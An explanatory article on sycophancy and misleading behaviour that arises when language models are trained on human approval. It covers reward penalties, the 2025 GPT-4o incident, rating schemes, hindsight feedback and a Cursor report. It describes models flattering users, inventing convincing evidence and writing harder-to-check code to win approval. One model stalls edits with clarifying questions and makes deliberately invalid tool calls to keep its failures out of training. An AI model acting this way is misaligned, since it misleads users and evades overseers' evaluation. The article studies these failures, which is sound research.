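If the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change to RLHF that stops a model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did before training. They prove that the solution is to use

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

on prompts that contain a false belief, and the ordinary reward on all others. The size of the penalty for each prompt is

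λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If corrections already have the advantage, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. In the original example, the penalty is ln 1.5, or 0.41, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%.

The method therefore keeps sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what was already there. A larger penalty could remove it, but would move the model further from the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using one penalty for all false-belief prompts. A single penalty would keep average agreement from rising, but would be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

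To penalize agreement, a developer must detect it, and people often express agreement through tone or their choice of facts. The developer must also know whether the user's belief is false; otherwise, the penalty would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. But a developer who can reliably identify false beliefs already has much of what they need to reward correct answers directly.

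Small gaps in detection can lead to much more agreement. Suppose a detector misses one in five of the agreeing answers in the example and makes no other mistakes. The missed answers keep their full advantage, so at strength 5 agreement rises to 50% instead of staying at 30%. The detector now misses about two-thirds of the agreeing answers, up from a fifth. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors in this way. They did not train a model with their penalty, so its effect on real models remains untested.

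Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a similar idea earlier, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used about 400 examples to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a neural network's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's activity as it scored them. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward. Some examples concerned the sentiment of film reviews, where the right answer was known. For these, they counted an answer as sycophantic only if it repeated the user's mistake, so that the probe would not learn to penalise all agreement.

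The researchers then asked a language model to comment on 300 poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. The researchers measured how much more often the comments became more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. As they picked the highest-scoring comment from larger sets, up to 32, this difference grew with the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a public reward model, but shrank with the penalised reward.

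With another reward model, Starling-RM, by contrast, selecting comments by the ordinary reward already made them less sycophantic, and the penalty strengthened the effect. Starling-RM had learned entirely from AI-generated preferences, while UltraRM's data included human ones. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that this may explain the difference, but they also note that Starling-RM was smaller and that the AI that supplied its training preferences was sycophantic. The result supports Shapira and colleagues' point that optimisation can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the reward.

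This is encouraging evidence for the penalty, but not for its use against agreeable falsehoods. A poem's quality has no ground truth, so the experiment measured flattery rather than factual error. Some of the probe's training data also came from the same task, with different poems. The researchers only selected among finished answers. Training the language model would have given it more opportunity to learn answers that the probe misjudges. They left for later work the question of how much the penalty harms other qualities of the answers.

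### What happened in deployed systems

The best-known sycophantic update was a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

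This explanation fits the theory. Suppose, for illustration, that a primary reward scores corrections 0.2 higher than agreement, while a thumbs-up signal scores agreement 0.4 higher than corrections. The combined reward is then higher for agreement if the thumbs-up signal has more than a third of the total weight. A signal that is useful in most conversations can therefore reverse the incentive in those where the user is wrong. However, OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal alone. The update also included changes to how the model used memory and fresher data.

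OpenAI's pre-release checks did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response. User approval influenced both the training and the decision to release the model, so any preference users had for agreement could affect both.

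Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and sometimes let volunteers test models earlier. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That may reduce the reward for momentary flattery, but satisfaction is still approval, and users can stay satisfied with a wrong answer until they discover the mistake. OpenAI later introduced evaluations of emotional reliance and mental health, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

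OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This resembles the penalty on agreement, though OpenAI did not describe it that way. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

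Those are large reductions, and the measurements from real conversations make it less likely that the model had only adapted to the test set. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reward. If similar graders supplied both the training signal and the measurements, any kind of agreement they overlooked would not show up in the results either.

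Meta had related problems with user signals in its AI characters, which people chat with for entertainment and company on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict what users would do after an answer, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

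In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations agreed closely with the annotator-based reward about which versions were better. The team nevertheless judged such signals unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users often gave no rating when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over useful questions.
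- Thumbs-ups tended to come at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues compare the resulting bias to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could do well by recognising the activity without judging the answer.
- Predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest answer.

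These biases can arise even when users don't prefer falsehoods, because a thumbs-up depends on when people give ratings and what they are doing, as well as on the answer. Thumbs-up ratings can therefore be accurate enough to compare two finished models and still be a poor target for training, because training reinforces answers that score well for any reason.

The twelfth version of Meta's model showed the same danger with a reward model. On users' conversations, the reward model preferred the new version's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long trial, the share of users who engaged with the characters barely changed, and those users engaged 2.9% less. Meta then aimed to keep these win rates below 65%, and used the predicted user signals only as additional scores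 when selecting answers for the model to imitate. Because Meta was trying to increase engagement, these results don't measure whether the characters became more or less truthful.

One of Meta's experiments also suggests that removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the model. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The team concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Another possible cause, suggested by the covariance condition, is that answers with emojis also had other qualities that raised their scores, such as warmth. A developer who stops rewarding agreement directly could have the same problem if agreeing answers also tend to be warmer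 or more confident.

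## Is it enough to ask raters about correctness separately?

Correcting a biased reward afterwards is difficult, so a developer might try to collect better ratings instead. The simplest change is to ask raters separately how satisfied they are with each answer and whether it is correct. In the diazepam example, the user could then give the reassuring answer full marks for satisfaction and still mark it wrong.

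Asking about correctness separately works only if the rater notices the error. A user who believes that wine and diazepam are safe together will probably give a reassuring answer high marks for both satisfaction and correctness. Researchers who have collected separate scores found that judgements of correctness often follow the rater's general impression of an answer, or how confidently it is worded.

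### Rating several qualities at once

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one of the best-documented public examples of asking raters about correctness separately. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and the final dataset contains 21,362 answers. The instructions describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating, which makes it similar to approval.

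Under the guidelines, an answer earns 4 for correctness if it is completely accurate and omits nothing necessary, 2 if it mixes correct and incorrect information, and 0 if it is entirely wrong. Annotators could also tick one box if an answer failed to address a false premise in the user's request, and another if they could not verify its key information. Both boxes would help identify agreeable falsehoods, but the reward models were trained only on the five scores.

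The scales can separate the two qualities in principle. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks for a "Yes or No" answer to whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answers "No" and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" both earn 4 for correctness, but the longer one earns only 3 for helpfulness because it ignores the requested format.

In practice, the two scores were nearly interchangeable. Their correlation was 0.943, so each score accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other (the correlation squared). In the original *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, the correlation was 0.8525, so the share was about 73%.

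Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more important because newer models almost always write coherently, leaving factual accuracy as the main difference between a good answer and a bad one. If so, the high correlation is good news, since it means that annotators found correct answers helpful. But there are other possible explanations:

- The correctness scale also covers completeness and whether the answer did what the user asked, so it overlaps with helpfulness by definition.
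- The same annotators gave both scores, so a good general impression could have raised both.
- HelpSteer2 used several annotators per answer and filtered their ratings heavily, while HelpSteer used only one. Reducing random noise in this way tends to strengthen a correlation.

The correlation cannot show which explanation is right, because the dataset has no independent record of which answers were true. If annotators had mistaken pleasing answers for correct ones, the two scores would also have matched closely.

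Agreement between annotators does not settle the question either. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, raised agreement about correctness from 0.47 in the first ratings to 0.79 in the final dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They clarified the guidelines, kept the three most similar ratings of each answer and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, discarding about half of all ratings. This filtering removes careless work, but it can also remove the only annotator who spotted an error.

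To test whether the extra scores improve a reward model, a follow-up experiment by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared a model trained on all five scores with one trained on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of good and bad answers, the helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 and the five-score model 92.4. Raters had scored helpfulness and correctness so similarly that the correctness ratings could add little. However, RewardBench does not focus on answers that endorse a user's mistake, where a separate correctness score should matter most.

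### Asking whether the evidence supports the answer

Another approach is to give raters something specific to check when asking about correctness. DeepMind did this with GopherCite, a model that supports each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable and relevant reply, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true. Raters who happened to know that an answer was false had to mark it as unsupported. Raters then chose which of two answers they preferred, so the form recorded relevance, evidence and approval separately.

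Raters did distinguish between plausibility and support. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page saying so. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, because it explained nothing. For a question about a poem, GopherCite gave an exact date that did not appear in the quoted lines, and raters marked the answer as plausible but unsupported.

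The best versions of GopherCite gave answers that were both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When the model declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters instead compared the answers with lists of correct and incorrect ones, they judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original Gopher model scored 21.2%, so learning to cite evidence barely improved this score.

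In one failure, GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. It answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. In another, it was asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. It answered "burn them" and cited the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggested that they knew these claims were not literally true, but the quotations supported them in a sense. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encouraged such answers. Few web pages say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a truthful answer would have been hard to support with a quotation.

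GopherCite's raters therefore checked whether a quotation supported an answer, which doesn't establish that the answer is true. A quotation makes an answer easier to check, but raters can still approve a falsehood if the source is wrong, unrepresentative or fictional. Many web pages may support an agreeable falsehood about health or politics.

### Combining two scores into one reward

Even if the correctness scores are accurate, training usually needs a single reward. Developers can combine satisfaction and correctness in at least three ways.

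A weighted sum multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results. Wang and colleagues used

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence,

with weights chosen because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench.

A threshold rejects any answer below a minimum level of correctness and ranks the rest by satisfaction. Menick and colleagues used a similar rule in the first stage of training GopherCite, which learned to imitate only answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. In the reinforcement learning stage, however, the reward was a prediction of which answer raters would prefer. The reward model also learned to predict whether an answer would pass both checks, but an answer did not have to pass them to earn a reward.

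A correctness-first rule always ranks the more correct answer higher and uses satisfaction only to break ties.

The table applies these rules to four invented replies to the diazepam user. The weighted sum uses NVIDIA's weights for helpfulness and correctness, and leaves out coherence, which is assumed to be equal for all four. The threshold requires a correctness score of at least 3.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Correctness | Weighted sum | Rank by weighted sum | Rank by threshold | Rank by correctness first |
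|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly reassurance that wine is fine | 4 | 1 | 3.40 | 2 | rejected | 4 |
| Blunt warning | 1 | 3 | 3.05 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sympathetic warning | 3 | 3 | 4.35 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Long pharmacology lecture | 0 | 4 | 3.20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The false reassurance scores higher than both the blunt warning and the lecture under the weighted sum, even though correctness has the larger weight and the rater knows that the reassurance is mostly wrong. Its three-point lead in satisfaction over the blunt warning adds 1.95, while its two-point deficit in correctness subtracts only 1.60. A model that can write the sympathetic warning would still score highest by writing it. But if all its corrections are blunt, training would push it towards the false reassurance.

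A larger weight on correctness can prevent this. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 4 and correctness has more than four times the weight of satisfaction, a one-point difference in correctness outweighs any difference in satisfaction. The weighted sum then produces the same ranking as the correctness-first rule and has the same drawback. The lecture ranks first because it scored one point higher on correctness, even though the user may not read it and the one-point difference may only reflect which annotators rated the answer.

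The threshold gives the most sensible ranking here, but it depends heavily on raters' verdicts. Suppose an answer gets its satisfaction score if it passes and zero if it fails. The blunt warning, with a satisfaction score of 1, averages 0.9 if raters pass it 90% of the time. The false reassurance, with a score of 4, averages 1.64 if raters pass it 41% of the time. That is the lowest false approval rate Wen and colleagues measured on their reading task. The false reassurance averages less than the blunt warning only if raters pass it less than 22.5% of the time.

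Combinations such as 4 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness must be rare in HelpSteer2, given how closely the two scores match. They would be more common if users gave the satisfaction scores and people who had checked the answers gave the correctness scores.

NVIDIA's training results do not show whether the weighted sum made models less truthful. Reinforcement learning with this reward lowered the model's TruthfulQA score from 0.60 to 0.56. But when Wang and colleagues used the same reward to select pairs of good and bad answers for a different training method, the final score was 0.63. They suspect the score fell because the reinforcement learning prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

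### Can raters keep the two judgements apart?

All three rules assume that correctness scores measure correctness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this assumption with two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance, repetition and refusal to answer. The 900 texts included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models, along with reference texts from the original datasets.

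The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. They used lasso regression, which gives each error a weight and sets the weakest weights to zero. Six of the ten kinds of error affected the score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request had much smaller ones.

This suggests that a developer who collects only overall ratings will learn little about factual accuracy. The raters who gave overall scores may care about facts but not have noticed the errors, since a refusal is obvious and a factual mistake takes time to find. The people checking for errors agreed less about factual mistakes (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). If they missed many mistakes or flagged correct statements, the estimated effect of factual errors would be too small.

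A second test examined the factual verdicts more directly. The researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but did not affect its accuracy, just as a correct recipe for sloe gin is still correct under a question about changing a tyre. The researchers instructed crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

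Crowdworkers rated the mismatched answer below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked mismatched answers as less relevant and did not penalise them for repetition or formatting, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an opinion of an answer, which then influences how they judge each specific error. The same effect could make a pleasing answer seem more accurate, even when raters score correctness separately.

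Judging correctness can also influence the overall score. When crowdworkers checked for errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked the errors more closely than those of people who gave only an overall score. Asking about correctness first may therefore make approval ratings more sensitive to mistakes. That helps a developer who wants a single, better rating, but it means two scores from the same person are not independent measurements.

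### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues next tested whether an answer's style affects how many errors people find. They used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

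| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instructions | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers found them less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. A reward based on the crowdworkers' verdicts would therefore have favoured the least accurate style. Complex language had a much weaker effect on crowdworkers, who found errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

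The figures come from only about 60 answers per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

Crowdworkers were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for every kind of error, which gave them little reason to spend long on any one claim. Raters can give a verdict without checking, even when a form requires a check, and data labeled as confirmed correctness would then record only whether the answers seemed correct.

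Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), so a developer who combined approval with these correctness verdicts would reward assertiveness twice. However, Cohere's Command 52B was less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 13B at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made Llama 2 more assertive, but the models differed in many other ways.

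### Training on verdicts of correctness

If raters' verdicts contain such biases, training could exploit them even when raters are never asked what they like. One of Wen and colleagues' experiments is relevant because its reward model was trained on verdicts of correctness instead of preferences.

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The language model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. Wen and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate human arguments. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of two reward models, trained either on 8,525 verdicts about arguments by people and GPT-4 or on 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons.

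For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded DeepSeek-Coder 7B for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. The reward imitated the way people check programs but did not come from human feedback.

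To measure the effects, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. They stated how confident they were that each answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They had three minutes, which was too short to read the whole passage, while the students had ten.

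| Reward used in training | False approval rate | Share of all verdicts that were wrong | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts of correctness (reading) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| General preferences (reading) | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Passing two easy tests (programming) | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The language models hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. The false approval rate rose by about 24 points with both reading rewards, so asking about correctness gave no visible protection. The two starting rates for reading differ partly because Wen and colleagues calculated each one only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

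Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the model was trained than before, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the increase. Lower effort does not explain it either, since readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its clearer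 structure made the mistake easy to find.

The reward model in the reading experiment may also have had little chance to learn what was correct. Wen and colleagues' list of training inputs includes the question, the two options, the answer and the argument, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the reward model could not check an argument against the passage and had to score it mainly on how convincing it looked. More careful human verdicts would not have solved this problem.

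### How reliable is this result?

The models in Wen and colleagues' 2024 paper were small even then, and they are now several generations old. Current models answer such questions correctly much more often, so raters have fewer errors to approve, though those errors may be harder to spot. We can therefore infer little about today's false approval rates from the old percentages.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious challenge about the training itself. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs, which they argue made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, and may explain much of the result. After correcting the problems in one of the three experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They describe this as a failed replication in the only setting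 they tried, so it does not directly test the other two.

The critics argue that these experiments may not show ordinary RLHF creating an incentive to mislead people, though they do not dispute that optimising for human feedback can create one. The rise in false approvals is therefore weak evidence about the effect of typical training. The rates before reinforcement learning are less affected, because they do not depend on how that stage worked.

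Separate research supports the general concern, though not the claim about correctness verdicts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace-based test, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and literally true statements that create a false impression. A rater who checks only whether each statement is true would miss the last kind, even if asked about correctness separately and given plenty of time to answer.

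## Does feedback improve when raters wait until the outcome is known?

Some wrong answers are hard to spot until someone uses them. For example, a faulty program can pass a few quick tests and then fail when someone relies on it. Hindsight feedback therefore has people rate an answer after they have seen its consequences.

In the main experiment on delayed rating, shoppers were about equally satisfied with an honest chatbot and a misleading one until they learned what they had bought. The method works best when an answer leads to a decision whose result is soon visible. Many false but agreeable answers never produce such a result, so developers also need other ways to find errors.

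### The forecast inside an immediate rating

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and asks a shop's chatbot about a model that lacks 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely says the model has it, the shopper buys the television and gives the chatbot a high rating. That rating depends on how well the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, and the expectation is too optimistic because it rests mainly on the false answer.

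In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the problem with two values. In simplified notation, s stands for the facts, z for the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) for the benefit the user can expect from acting on z when the facts are s.

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a model of the world that is independent of the chatbot's answer

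The answer influences z in both formulas because it affects what the user decides to do. It also influences which facts enter the average, but only in the foresight value.

In the television example, suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The false answer leaves the shopper 95% sure that the television has 8K, so its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Its hindsight value is −1 because the purchase turns out to be unsuitable. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, so both its values are 0. If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with these values as scores, they prefer the false answer 71% of the time before the outcome is known and 27% of the time afterwards.

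Some consequences take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees N steps of the outcome misjudges the difference between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest − lowest benefit per step) / (1 − γ),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later benefits less weight. With γ at 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Waiting briefly therefore guarantees little when much of the benefit or harm comes late. The proof also assumes that raters judge correctly the part of the outcome they have seen.

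### Simulating the outcome

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to the results of bad advice is hard to justify. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model therefore simulates them. In the shopping task, the method works as follows:

1. A simulated customer visits two online shops, each with a chatbot and three products. The chatbots have a table of every product's price and features. The customer cannot see the features and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.
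2. After each conversation, the customer buys a product or leaves without one.
3. The simulation reveals the result. With partial hindsight, the customer gets limited information, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the customer gets all the relevant information.
4. The customer says which shop gave better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices, either through a reward model or directly.

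For comparison, they trained other copies of the chatbot on choices that the customer made without step 3.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the outcomes. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons, none of them made by people. To check the simulation, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people. Llama-3.1-70B chose the same shop as the majority in all ten and took the same actions as people 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since matching the majority in all ten is compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

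The researchers used similar tasks for restaurant recommendations and online courses. Their utility score was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if the choice did not meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B after reinforcement learning. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

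| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that nearly always satisfied its customers but usually led them to a bad purchase. It also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks, while hindsight training raised utility.

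The chatbots' answers differed, for example, when one television's listing did not say whether it could play 3D films. Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the television could, and recommended it as the cheapest choice. The version trained with hindsight said that the feature was not specified and recommended the cheaper of the two televisions that did have it.

### Testing the chatbots with people

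Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 people to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. For a single shopping task, each participant asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

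| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to choose the more honest chatbot, but people rated it more than a point higher once they knew the outcome. The result also holds for real raters, whereas the training results depended on simulated ones.

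However, the participants tested the finished chatbots and supplied no training data. The study shows that training on simulated hindsight can produce a chatbot that serves people better, but it does not show that training on real people's later ratings would work as well. The setting also favoured hindsight, because participants made pretend purchases with a clear requirement and the researchers immediately told buyers the truth.

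The benefit was much smaller on a general test of sycophancy, which measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change. Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before the shopping training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight (lower is better). Liang and colleagues give no margin of error, so the differences could partly be chance. Hindsight training improved average accuracy on tests of invented information more clearly, from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

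The shopping task may explain this pattern. When the chatbot invented a product feature, customers made bad purchases, so feedback given in hindsight discouraged it from inventing features. The chatbot got little practice in correcting people because the customers had no mistaken beliefs about the products, only preferences.

### Wrong simulations and lucky outcomes

A simulated outcome can also be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that this does less damage than a user's wrong forecast, because the chatbot cannot influence the simulation by what it tells the user. Suppose there is a probability e that the simulation wrongly reports that the television has 8K. The hindsight value of the false answer is then e − (1 − e), or 2e − 1. The honest answer's value is 0, so errors shrink its advantage but do not reverse it as long as e is under 50%. The results with the chatbot's own model, which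 simulated outcomes less accurately, fit this argument.

Consistent errors are more serious. In the shopping task, the right answers were in a table, but a simulation of medical advice would have to rely on what the model learned in training. If the training data contained the same misconception as the user's message, the simulated outcome could make a false answer that agrees with the user look correct every time.

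Real outcomes avoid this problem but depend on luck. Suppose, for illustration, that drinking wine with diazepam causes serious harm on one evening in 50. Then 49 of every 50 users who accept the chatbot's reassurance have a pleasant evening and may rate the reassurance highly in hindsight. Users who heed the warning miss the wine and never learn whether it would have harmed them. If a pleasant evening is worth 1 and serious harm is worth −100, drinking has an average value of 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the warning is better. A developer who counted only how many users were happy afterwards would reward the reassurance 98% of the time. Simulation can reduce the effect of luck by letting a developer run the same decision many times and average the results.

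### Outcomes that nobody sees

Users who do not act on an answer often never learn whether it was correct. In Liang and colleagues' study, participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. A chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a suitable product would therefore not have received a lower rating for it.

Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, had a similar problem when it trained its coding model, Composer, on how users responded to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that part of the reward came from Composer's edits to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed the change while monitoring how often the model edited code, and adjusted the reward.

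Composer also exploited the team's practice of discarding examples in which it made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. It learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. The team fixed this by counting the invalid requests as bad results. Developers who use hindsight feedback also have to choose whether to discard cases with missing outcomes or count them as bad, and discarding them can reward a model for avoiding evaluation.

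Even users who act on a chatbot's advice may see only part of the outcome. One simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 model that had them but falsely said it was the only suitable option, when another cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model. With partial hindsight, the customer learned only whether the purchase met the requirement and had no way to discover the cheaper option.

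Ratings from real conversations suggest that unnoticed errors are a practical problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-ups more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Thumbs-ups were much less common than average when users had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not really theirs. Users often expressed regret in those conversations.

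This pattern is consistent with ratings falling only when people notice that something has gone wrong. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because Sharma, McCain and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a better answer. The classifier also relied partly on expressions of regret to identify the conversations with low ratings, so the link between regret and low ratings is partly a result of how those conversations were identified.

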